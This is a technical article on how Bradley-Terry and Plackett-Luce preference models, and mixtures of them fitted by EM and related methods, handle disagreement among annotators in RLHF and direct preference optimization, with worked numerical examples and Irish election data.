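# Mixtures of Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models for heterogeneous human preferences, compared with aggregation by subgroup

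## Preference models and what one model does with disagreement

A preference model is a statistical model that gives the probability that a person will pick each option from a set, or rank the options in a certain order. Statisticians have long used such models to rate players from the results of games, and developers of AI systems now use them to turn human judgments about a system's outputs into a training target. The people who give those judgments disagree, often about taste and sometimes about values, but developers usually fit one model to all their judgments.

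### From comparisons to a policy

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, collects human comparisons of its responses, fits a reward model to those comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

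The annotator only reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer, and it outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and response together. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a leading model. According to Lambert, it is used largely for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, while separate training covers problems whose answers a program can check.

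What comes out at the end is a policy, meaning the probabilities with which the trained system gives each response. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, the policy could drift to responses unlike any that the annotators saw, where the reward model is unreliable. The best policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

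*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves this formula for the reward in terms of the policy and substitutes the result for the reward in the preference model. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), therefore fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model.

### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

The preference model in this pipeline is usually the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Zermelo had arrived at it in 1929, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each response has a strength w, a positive number, and the chance that an annotator chooses A over B is A's share of the two strengths:

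P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

The reward r is the logarithm of the strength. In terms of rewards the same formula reads

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the choice probabilities. If A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1, an annotator chooses A over B with probability 6/9, A over C with probability 6/7, and B over C with probability 3/4. To fit the model, the developer starts with the annotators' choices and searches for the rewards that make those choices most probable.

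The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings. The annotator picks a favourite from the whole set with probability proportional to strength, then a second from those left by the same rule, and so on down. For three responses,

P(A, then B, then C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C))

With strengths 6, 3 and 1 this comes to 6/10 × 3/4, or 0.45. The other five rankings work the same way:

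| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6/10 × 3/4 | 0.450 |
| A, C, B | 6/10 × 1/4 | 0.150 |
| B, A, C | 3/10 × 6/7 | 0.257 |
| B, C, A | 3/10 × 1/7 | 0.043 |
| C, A, B | 1/10 × 6/9 | 0.067 |
| C, B, A | 1/10 × 3/9 | 0.033 |

A comes ahead of C in three of these rankings. Their probabilities add up to 0.857, or 6/7, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for that pair. This match holds in general, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes a proof. One way to see why is to give each response an alarm that rings after a random (exponential) waiting time, at a rate equal to the response's strength. The order in which the alarms ring follows the Plackett-Luce model. Whether A's alarm rings before C's depends only on those two alarms, and the odds that it does are w(A) to w(C).

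Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, however. If responses A, B and C have equal strength, A ranks above both others with probability 1/3, whereas multiplying the two pair probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/4. This matters because developers often split rankings into pairs before training.

Both models use Luce's assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. The standard objection uses the example of a commuter who is evenly split between a car and a red bus. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the commuter has no reason to drive less often, but under Luce's assumption the car's share falls from a half to a third. Language models often produce near-duplicate responses, so the objection also applies to preferences over their responses.

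The same strengths show how β works when the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability. With β = 1, the trained policy gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the annotator's chances of picking each one first. With β = 0.1, it gives A about 99.9% of the time and almost never gives B, even though the annotator would choose B over A in one comparison out of three.

### Two reasons why labels conflict

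Suppose annotators chose A over B in 60% of comparisons. Every annotator might lean towards A and pick it 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators might always pick A and the other 40% always pick B. The pooled counts are the same in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model fits the same strengths, in the ratio 3 to 2. Asking each annotator the same question twice would distinguish the cases, because annotators who only lean towards A would repeat their answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while those with firm views would always repeat it.

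The usual justification for the Bradley-Terry formula fits only people who favor one option but don't always choose it. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, describe a voter who has a fixed utility for each option, perceives it with a random error on each occasion, and chooses the option with the higher perceived utility. This is a reasonable account of one wavering person, but fitting one such model to a crowd treats a dissenting annotator as someone who misperceived a utility that everyone shares. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the same point about RLHF in general, which treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a common truth.

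Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity and random errors. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and has mostly well-off users. Most feedback favours other content over information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits the well-off majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

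In real data, annotators disagree with one another and also change their own answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the second figure is not far from the 50% expected by chance. Inconsistency also does not always average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no preference on some items and answer anyway. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

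Disagreement between people is at least as common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. They found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, after setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. They sorted a sample by hand and attribute most of the conflict to individual taste and vague prompts rather than to mistakes. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and people differ over how much they want to read. The sorting relies on the researchers' own reading of the examples, since they did not ask the annotators to judge the pairs again.

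In principle, a Bradley-Terry model could at least represent disagreement about a pair as a small gap in reward. Zhang and colleagues trained such models and found that the predicted gaps were often similar on pairs where annotators disagreed and pairs where they agreed, even when the training data included every individual label instead of the majority's choice.

### The fitted order is the Borda order

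If each voter has a firm ranking but the rankings differ between voters, a single model ranks the responses by the Borda rule, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. Under this rule, a response earns one point for every response below it on each voter's ballot. Dividing its total by the number of voters gives the sum, over all its rivals, of the share of voters who prefer it to that rival.

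The equivalence holds under ideal conditions: unlimited data, all pairs compared equally often, and a reward for each response that can take any value. At the best fit, a small change in any one reward leaves the loss flat. For a response y this first-order condition works out as

sum over rivals z of P(y over z) = sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y in the data, and the right side is the score the fitted model predicts. The model therefore reproduces each response's total wins, though its predictions may be wrong for every individual pair. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if y were also compared with itself and tied, makes the right side f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. Since f is the same function for every response and increases with t, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda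 score. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition back to Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues stated the result for RLHF.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red earns 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward although three of the five voters rank blue first. Solving the first-order conditions gives strengths of roughly 4.7 for red, 3.5 for blue and 1 for green. The fitted model therefore predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of the voters prefer red to blue.

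Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure, because blue wins a majority against each of the other colours. In red's favour, no voter ranks it last, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda winners as compromises to which no subgroup strongly objects, though they grant the old complaint that such winners tend to be bland. Green's effect on the result is harder to defend. Without green in the comparisons, blue beats red by three votes to two, so the choice between red and blue depends on whether annotators also saw a third colour that nobody ranks first.

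Many developers depart from the ideal conditions by reducing the labels on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting a model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. Blue then comes first, reversing the outcome under Borda.

### A cycle that no single model can represent

A single model fails even more badly on some populations. Another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues has three voters. From best to worst, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority preferences are circular even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

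Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why no rewards fit. A share of 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1, so red's reward would have to exceed blue's, blue's would have to exceed green's, and green's would have to exceed red's, each by log 2. These three differences must sum to zero because they start and end at red, but they sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three colours the same reward and every pair a probability of one half, which is the same fit that three people choosing by coin toss would produce in place of Ana, Bob and Carla.

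According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), three labelers are enough to make at least one cycle nearly certain as the number of responses grows, under mild assumptions about how labelers' rankings vary. One cycle may do little harm if it lies among responses that nobody wants. But the five voters above have no cycle, and a single model still puts their colours in an order that the majority rejects.

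One way to handle disagreement among annotators is to infer a few unobserved types of annotator from their choices and give each type its own preference model. Another is to divide the annotators into groups by a stated rule and give each group its own distribution over the responses.

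## The case for latent types: what a mixture assumes

A mixture model gives each latent type, or unobserved class of annotators, its own strengths and a mixing weight, which is the type's share of the population. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, define the version for rankings. With K types, mixing weights α₁ to α_K that sum to 1, and a Plackett-Luce model P_k for each type,

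P(ranking) = α₁ × P₁(ranking) + … + α_K × P_K(ranking)

A ranking of two responses is just one comparison. For pairs, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, point out, the formula becomes a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

P(A over B) = sum over types k of α_k × w_k(A) / (w_k(A) + w_k(B))

The formula assumes that each annotator receives a type at random, with probabilities equal to the mixing weights, and then makes every choice according to that type's model. The analyst sees the choices but not the type.

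### A population with two types

Suppose 60% of annotators give responses A, B and C strengths 6, 3 and 1, and the other 40% give them strengths 1, 3 and 6. The larger type leans towards A and the smaller one towards C, while B sits in the middle for both. Across the population, an annotator chooses A over B with probability

0.6 × 6/9 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.500

The other probabilities work the same way:

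| Choice | A-leaning (60%) | C-leaning (40%) | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| A over C | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.571 |
| B over C | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| A first of three | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| B first of three | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| C first of three | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 |

No single Bradley-Terry model reproduces the population's three pair probabilities. Bradley-Terry odds are ratios of strengths, so the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In this population, the odds of A over B are 1.0 and the odds of B over C are 1.4 (0.583 to 0.417), so the odds of A over C would have to be 1.4, but they are 1.33.

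The best single Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C strengths of about 1.36, 1.38 and 1. Its probabilities are 0.496 for A over B, 0.575 for A over C and 0.579 for B over C, each within half a percentage point of the true value. An analyst would need roughly 40,000 comparisons of each pair, all from different annotators, to have an 80% chance of detecting the misfit with a standard test.

The single fit distorts the order of the responses more. It ranks B first because B has the highest Borda score (1.083, against 1.071 for A and 0.845 for C), even though A is the most common first choice, at 40%, and B only ties with A head to head. B is a compromise, as red was among the colours, but the fitted rewards don't show this.

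### Voting blocs in Irish elections

Mixtures of this kind are much older than language models. Croon and Luijkx (1993), in *Latent Structure Models for Ranking Data*, added latent classes to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and applied it to rankings from a cross-national survey of political values. The best worked-out early example comes from Ireland, where voters rank the candidates on the ballot. Gormley and Murphy (2007), in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, studied the presidential election of 1997, using opinion polls from the campaign and an exit poll of 2,498 voters. Their mixture for the exit poll had four components. The strengths in each row sum to 1, apart from rounding, so each is the chance that a member of that component ranks the candidate first:

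| Share of voters | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 27% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 36% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 14% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Gormley and Murphy interpret the components as voting blocs. Banotti and McAleese each had a bloc of firm supporters, and the largest bloc liked the high-profile candidates of the bigger parties. Scallon, a conservative independent, led in the smallest bloc. Six weeks earlier, the first poll had shown only one component. In a poll from early October, the best fit put 40% of respondents in a noise component, which gives every candidate the same strength. This component absorbs voters who fit nowhere else, so they may have nothing in common.

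They also fitted mixtures to actual ballots from Dublin West, a constituency with nine candidates and 29,988 valid votes in the 2002 general election. The best mixture had fifteen components and used Benter's model, a variant of Plackett-Luce in which lower choices can be more random than higher ones. In two of the components, nearly all the support went to Fianna Fáil's two candidates. The two components differed in their next preferences, which in one clearly favoured the Progressive Democrats, Fianna Fáil's partner in government.

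These blocs match what political scientists had written about Irish voters, but this is a weak check because Gormley and Murphy interpreted the blocs after seeing them, and the ballots don't record who cast them. The number of blocs also depended on the selection method. A criterion that penalises extra parameters selected the mixtures above, whereas cross-validation always favoured the largest number tried, which Gormley and Murphy attributed to overfitting. Zhao and colleagues later questioned whether the four blocs from the exit poll are the only set that fits it that well.

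### Four assumptions

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply the idea to language models. Their method, EM-DPO, extends direct preference optimization to train one policy for each latent type. They explicitly assume that there are finitely many types and that the prompts an annotator sees are unrelated to the annotator's type. Their formulas also require that everyone of a type shares one preference model and that an annotator's choices are independent given the type.

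A mixture with finitely many types assumes that preferences do not vary continuously. If annotators' preference for brevity varies continuously from weak to strong, no finite list of types describes them exactly. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences most likely do vary continuously, but defend types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret.

All members of a type share one model, so the mixture assumes that they have the same choice probabilities. In the two-type population, every A-leaning annotator has a 2/3 chance of choosing A over B. The assumption would fail if two-thirds of a type always chose A and the rest always chose B.

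Luce's assumption of fixed odds between any two options still holds within each type but not across the whole population, which is an advantage of mixtures. For example, annotators split evenly between A and B, but when C is also available, 40% choose A and 30% choose B, so the odds of A over B rise from 1.0 to 1.33. Most of those who choose C are C-leaning annotators, who would otherwise have chosen B over A three times out of four. A mixture can handle the red and blue buses in the same way if half the commuters prefer cars and half prefer buses, since the new bus then takes its riders mainly from the old one. It does not help with a single commuter who wavers between car and bus. Gormley and Murphy acknowledge the same limitation in their models and judge that it does little harm with Irish voters.

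Independence given the type has a precise form. For one annotator,

P(all choices) = sum over types k of α_k × P_k(choice 1) × P_k(choice 2) × …

Once the type is known, an annotator's earlier choices then don't help predict later ones. This rules out effects of fatigue, memory of earlier answers, and any personal habit that the type does not capture. The assumption is easy to satisfy in a simulation. In one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators from four countries, who answered opinion questions at random in proportion to national poll results. A simulated Mexican, for example, had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers. A real Mexican who supports this probably also answers related questions in a similar spirit, but the simulated one answers each question independently. The experiment can show whether the method works when the assumption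 is true, but not how well it works when real people violate it.

Chidambaram and colleagues argue that prompts are unrelated to an annotator's type because developers assign them to annotators at random. But people who use a chatbot write their own prompts. A student who asks about financial aid is more likely than others to need it, so the prompt is evidence about the student's type, and fixed mixing weights will be wrong for that conversation.

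### Types of people and types of comparison

In the formula for one annotator's choices, the type is drawn at random once and stays the same for every choice. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) calls this "persistent annotator identity" and criticises methods that lose it by averaging over hidden context separately for each response. Mollica and Tardella (2015), in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, likewise give each person one unobserved group label. They contrast this with grade-of-membership models, in which a person belongs partly to several groups at each stage of a ranking.

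Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, attach the type to the single comparison instead, and they let the weights depend on the prompt x:

P(A over B, given x) = sum over types k of α_k(x) × P_k(A over B, given x)

This removes the assumption that prompts are unrelated to type. It also removes the annotator from the formula. Each comparison has its own type, so two choices by one person are no more closely related than choices by two strangers who see the same prompts.

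Suppose annotators in the two-type population compare A and C twice. If each annotator has a fixed type, they repeat their answer 75.5% of the time, because each type favours one side by 6 to 1. If a new type is drawn at random for every comparison, they repeat it only 51% of the time. The pooled share for A is 57.1% in both cases, so they cannot be distinguished using a dataset without annotator identities.

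The components of a comparison-level mixture therefore need not represent types of people, and in the main experiments of Shen and colleagues they do not. The training data came from two datasets with separate judgments for each attribute, HelpSteer2 (correctness, verbosity and others) and RPR (clarity, humour and others). For each attribute, the researchers labelled the response with the higher rating as preferred. They then pooled the pairs from all attributes, so the same two responses could appear more than once with opposite labels.

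The fitted components roughly followed the attributes. On RPR, one component matched all the clarity labels but only 33% of the creativity labels, while another matched 28% of the clarity labels and 90% of the creativity labels. Clarity and creativity are criteria, and one annotator could easily use both on different occasions. Li and colleagues attach a type to each ranking, so a type can represent either a group of annotators or an evaluation criterion, and they apply their method to both.

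A mixture can still assume that there are kinds of people when its weights vary from person to person. In *A mixture of experts model for rank data*, Gormley and Murphy (2008) let the weights depend on each voter's characteristics, but each component still describes a kind of voter. They found that age and satisfaction with the government were important in an Irish presidential election. The link to age is also evidence for the blocs from outside the rankings, which the earlier analysis lacked.

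Mixtures can even fit the choices of a single chooser. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare the same items many times. Some of the answers formed cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers explain such cycles with a mixture in which each answer comes from one of several consistent orderings, and they found that mixtures often predicted new answers better than a single ordering.

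They suggest that these orderings reflect the different values of the many people whose writing and feedback went into training. Some of their own results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities has more people took the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted components, although the question has a right answer. On the car dilemmas, fitting GPT-OSS 20B's answers took 3.9, while fitting those of a crowd of humans took only 2.6. The comparison with humans is rough, because their answers came from an existing dataset with uneven numbers of answers per pair. Still, a good fit with several components is not enough to show that several kinds of people, or several sets of values, produced the data.

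### What a single model loses

Shen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for mixtures. They prove that if people fall into types, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that remains however flexible its reward function is. They measure error by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator made. Their lower bound is

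loss ≥ 2ρK × V + H

K is the number of types, and every type has a share of at least ρ on every prompt. V measures disagreement between types. For each prompt, it is the variance across types of a type's average probability of preferring the first response in a pair to the second. The bound uses the average of this variance over prompts. H is the randomness that remains in the labels once the type is known.

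Every model's expected loss includes H, because an annotator who picks A over C six times out of seven is partly unpredictable even to someone who knows the annotator's type. H is 0.536 in the two-type population when all pairs are equally common, whereas predicting 50% for every choice gives a loss of 0.693.

V is zero in the theorem's setting. Both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same language model, so their order is arbitrary and each type prefers the first response half the time on average. The bound then consists entirely of label randomness, all of which also applies to a mixture.

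V can be positive if the order of the responses carries information. Suppose annotators only ever compare A with C, and A always comes first. A-leaning annotators then prefer the first response with probability 6/7 and C-leaning ones with probability 1/7, and the bound is 0.204 + 0.410. The second term, two-thirds of the total, is still label randomness. The first term also applies beyond single models, because the proof doesn't require the prediction to come from a difference in rewards. The bound holds for any predictor that isn't given the annotator's type, including the true mixture when it predicts a new annotator's choice.

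The exact losses in the two-type population give a clearer picture of where the error comes from:

| Predictor | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.6931 |
| Best single Bradley-Terry model | 0.6851 |
| True mixture, type unknown | 0.6851 |
| True mixture, type known | 0.5363 |

Replacing the single model with the true mixture lowers the loss by only about 0.00003, while knowing the annotator's type lowers it by 0.149. About 78% of the single model's loss comes from randomness in the labels, and nearly all the rest comes from not knowing the annotator's type.

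Restricting the model to one set of rewards increases the loss more when preferences form a cycle. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the three voters in the Condorcet cycle, the single model's loss is 0.693. A mixture that contains their three rankings has a loss of 0.637 when the voter's identity is not given, and zero when it is. The bound from Shen and colleagues does not detect this failure, which is one of the clearest for a single model. The bound is zero here because V is zero and voters with firm rankings add no randomness to the labels.

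Their experiments are better evidence, and the results are broadly consistent with these calculations. On HelpSteer2, a mixture with fixed weights predicted 76.0% of labels correctly, against 76.3% for a single reward model. On RPR, the mixture did much better than the single model, with 78.4% against 65.9%, but with a larger underlying model it did slightly worse, with 60.6% against 62.2%. The single model is a weak baseline on RPR, because a single model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 77.5% there. The gains over a single model were more consistent when the mixture received a description of the criterion in use and adjusted its weights after 50 labelled examples per attribute. Accuracy was then 78.3% on HelpSteer2 and 82.2% on RPR, or 84.4% on RPR with the larger model.

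A developer without such a description must infer an annotator's type from their choices. In the two-type population, an annotator who picks A over C in a single comparison is A-leaning with probability 0.9, and one who picks C is C-leaning with probability 0.8.

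## How the mixtures are fitted

Those two probabilities come from the true strengths and mixing weights. A developer doesn't know these values and has to estimate them from the same choices that provide some evidence of each annotator's type.

### Why the likelihood is hard to maximise

As with a single model, the usual aim is to find the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Let L_k be the probability that type k gives to everything one annotator chose, which is the product of the type's probabilities for the separate choices. The log-likelihood of the mixture is then

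sum over annotators of log(α₁ × L₁ + … + α_K × L_K)

With only one type, the logarithm turns the product of choice probabilities into a sum with one term per choice. For the Bradley-Terry model this sum is concave in the rewards, so every local maximum is a global maximum, and any hill-climbing method will reach it. With several types, each annotator's likelihood is a sum over types, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. Every type's rewards therefore appear in every annotator's term, and the best rewards for one type depend on those of all the others.

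The mixture's likelihood also has more than one peak. In the two-type population, swapping the names of the two types gives a second solution that fits equally well. Averaging the rewards and weights of these two solutions gives both types strengths of about 2.4, 3 and 2.4. The mixture is then a single model and fits worse than either solution, so the likelihood is not concave.

### Expectation-maximization

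If the developer knew every annotator's type, they could fit each type's model to its members' choices in the ordinary way and set the mixing weights to each type's share of the annotators. Expectation-maximization (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in general form in 1977, replaces the unknown types with probabilities and improves them in each round. The developer starts with a guess at all the parameters and then alternates between two steps.

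The E-step computes each annotator's responsibilities by Bayes' rule:

responsibility of type k = α_k × L_k / (α₁ × L₁ + … + α_K × L_K)

Suppose an annotator in the two-type population chose A over B and A over C. The probability of these choices is 2/3 × 6/7 = 0.571 for the A-leaning type and 1/4 × 1/7 = 0.036 for the C-leaning type. Multiplying by the mixing weights gives 0.343 and 0.014, which sum to 0.357. The A-leaning type's responsibility is therefore 0.343/0.357 = 0.96.

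The M-step updates the parameters. A type's new mixing weight is its average responsibility over all annotators. The developer then refits each type's model to everyone's choices, weighting each annotator's choices by that type's responsibility for the annotator. The choices of the annotator above get a weight of 0.96 in the A-leaning type's model and 0.04 in the C-leaning type's.

Suppose 70 annotators from the population each make these two comparisons, and their answers match the expected frequencies exactly:

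| Choices | Annotators | Responsibility of the A-leaning type | Counted as A-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C | 25 | 0.96 | 24 |
| A over B, C over A | 10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| B over A, A over C | 15 | 0.80 | 12 |
| B over A, C over A | 20 | 0.10 | 2 |

The last column adds to 42, so the new mixing weight is 42/70, or 0.6. Of these 42, 28 chose A over B and 36 chose A over C. The refitted probabilities are therefore 2/3 and 6/7, which correspond to strengths of 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C. EM started at the true parameters in this example, and the update left them unchanged.

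The estimates change when the fit starts from a worse guess. If the two types start with equal weights, and the first favours A over each rival by 2 to 1 while the second favours each rival over A by 2 to 1, one round raises the first type's probability of choosing A over C from 0.667 to 0.753. Later rounds may not end at 6, 3 and 1, because two comparisons per annotator are too few to determine the mixture's five unknowns.

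A round of EM never lowers the likelihood. To see why, split an annotator among the types in any proportions γ₁ to γ_K that sum to 1. By Jensen's inequality,

log(α₁ × L₁ + … + α_K × L_K) ≥ sum over types k of γ_k × log(α_k × L_k / γ_k)

The E-step makes the two sides equal at the current parameters by setting the proportions to the responsibilities. The M-step then maximises the right side, which is easy because each type's parameters appear in separate terms. The left side rises at least as much as the right, so an iteration never lowers it, but the algorithm may converge to a local maximum below the global one.

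### Refitting the strengths

In the small example, the refit only required reading off two proportions. In general, the strengths that best fit a set of Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce choices have no formula, even for one type. Each choice contributes

log(strength of the chosen option) − log(total strength of the options available)

and the second logarithm ties all the strengths together. Gormley and Murphy dealt with this in their work on rankings by adding a minorization step, which Hunter had used for single models. The curve −log(t) lies above each of its tangents. Replacing it with its tangent at the current total gives a simpler function that lies below the true one and touches it at the current strengths, so the argument for EM applies again. The simpler function has a separate term for each strength, and maximising it gives

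new strength of y = (weighted number of times y was chosen) / (sum of weight ÷ current total strength, over the choices where y was available)

where the weight of a choice is the annotator's responsibility. For a ranking, each stage counts as one choice from the options left.

For the A-leaning type in the example, the weighted counts are 64 choices of A, 14 of B and 6 of C. If all three strengths start at 1, every pair has a total strength of 2. A was available in 84 weighted choices, so its new strength is 64/(84/2), or 1.52. B and C were each available in 42, so their new strengths are 14/21 and 6/21, or 0.67 and 0.29. Scaled to add up to 10, the strengths are 6.15, 2.69 and 1.15 after one update, 6.04, 2.92 and 1.03 after two, and 6.01, 2.98 and 1.01 after three.

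These updates don't have to run to convergence within each M-step, since a single update raises the likelihood. Most of the computing time goes into passing through all the data at each update. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one update takes a number of operations proportional to the number of rankings, the number of types and the square of the number of responses.

### Matching moments

Zhao and colleagues avoid these repeated passes with a method of moments for two types and four responses. It reads the data once and records 20 frequencies: how often each response comes first (4), how often each ordered pair fills the top two places (12), and how often four particular complete rankings occur (4). The mixture predicts each frequency, such as the 40% of rankings with A first in the two-type population. The method then searches for the weights and strengths that minimise the sum of squared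 differences between predicted and observed frequencies. Because the search uses only these 20 frequencies, its running time does not depend on the number of rankings.

The moment method's estimate provably converges to the true parameters as the data grow, if no parameter is too close to zero. In simulations on 2,000 datasets of up to 2,000 rankings each, the method was much faster than EM with minorization, and its running time grew more slowly with the number of rankings. Above 1,000 rankings, its mean squared error was also smaller.

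The accuracy comparison supports the moment method when computing time is short, but it does not show which method is more accurate at convergence. To keep the running times comparable, Zhao and colleagues stopped EM after 10 or 20 rounds, whether or not it had converged. EM's error did not shrink as the data grew, which suggests that it had stopped too early, since a maximum-likelihood estimate should become more accurate with more rankings. Zhao and colleagues also suggest using the moment estimate as EM's starting point.

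### Sampling the parameters

EM and the moment method each return one set of parameters, without showing how much those parameters could change and still fit almost as well. Mollica and Tardella take a Bayesian approach. They give the strengths gamma priors and the mixing weights a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for shares that sum to 1, and draw many sets of parameters from the posterior distribution.

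The data record only the order in which the alarms that generate a Plackett-Luce ranking rang, so their sampler also draws the waiting times between them. Given those times, the strengths have a gamma distribution, and the awkward logarithm of a total no longer appears. In each round, the sampler draws a type for every person, then the waiting times, the strengths and the weights, each conditional on the rest. Mollica and Tardella ran 22,000 rounds, discarded the first 2,000, and used the remaining draws to measure the uncertainty of every parameter.

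A version of EM finds the most probable parameters, and the sampler starts from them. With completely flat priors, this version reduces to Gormley and Murphy's algorithm for the classical fit.

When the method was applied to 435 customers who ranked six features of a car, the fit with two types put 71% of customers in a type that cared most about exterior and interior design. The other 29% cared most about price, which they would rank first with a probability of 0.44. The two-type mixture narrowly passed a check of whether it could reproduce how often customers ranked each feature first, while a single Plackett-Luce model failed it.

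### Hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF

A reward model for language has far too many parameters for these updates, but fitting can still alternate between assigning annotators to types and updating each type's model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the E-step by assigning each annotator wholly to the type whose reward model gives that annotator's choices the highest probability, ignoring the mixing weights. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps.

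In the experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 training users, 30 in each of two groups with different instructions about what to prefer. On three such datasets, the algorithm placed every user in the right group within four rounds. This was an easy case because there were only two groups, they were equal in size, and the number of groups was known.

Hard assignment can distort the types when each annotator makes few choices. If it starts from the true strengths, it puts the 40 of the 70 annotators above who chose A over C in the A-leaning type and the 30 who chose C over A in the other. After refitting, the A-leaning type's probability of choosing A over C rises from 6/7 to 1, which makes the reward gap between A and C infinite, and its probability of choosing A over B falls from 0.667 to 0.625. EM avoids both errors because it counts annotators whose type is uncertain partly towards each type.

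The distortion shrinks as each annotator provides more data. If each annotator compared A with C ten times, the evidence would favor the wrong type, or neither type, for fewer than 1% of annotators.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues keep the fractional responsibilities and drop the reward models. In direct preference optimization, a policy already implies a reward, so each type's model can itself be a policy π_k. With π₀ as the starting model,

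P_k(A over B) = σ(β × log(π_k(A) / π₀(A)) − β × log(π_k(B) / π₀(B)))

A type therefore favours A over B if its policy has raised A's probability by a larger factor than B's. The E-step puts the resulting preference probabilities into the formula for responsibilities. The M-step again sets the mixing weights to the average responsibilities, and it trains each type's policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's comparisons by the type's responsibility for that annotator. The method also accepts choices from three or more responses, where the probability of a choice is the chosen response's implied strength divided by the total for the set.

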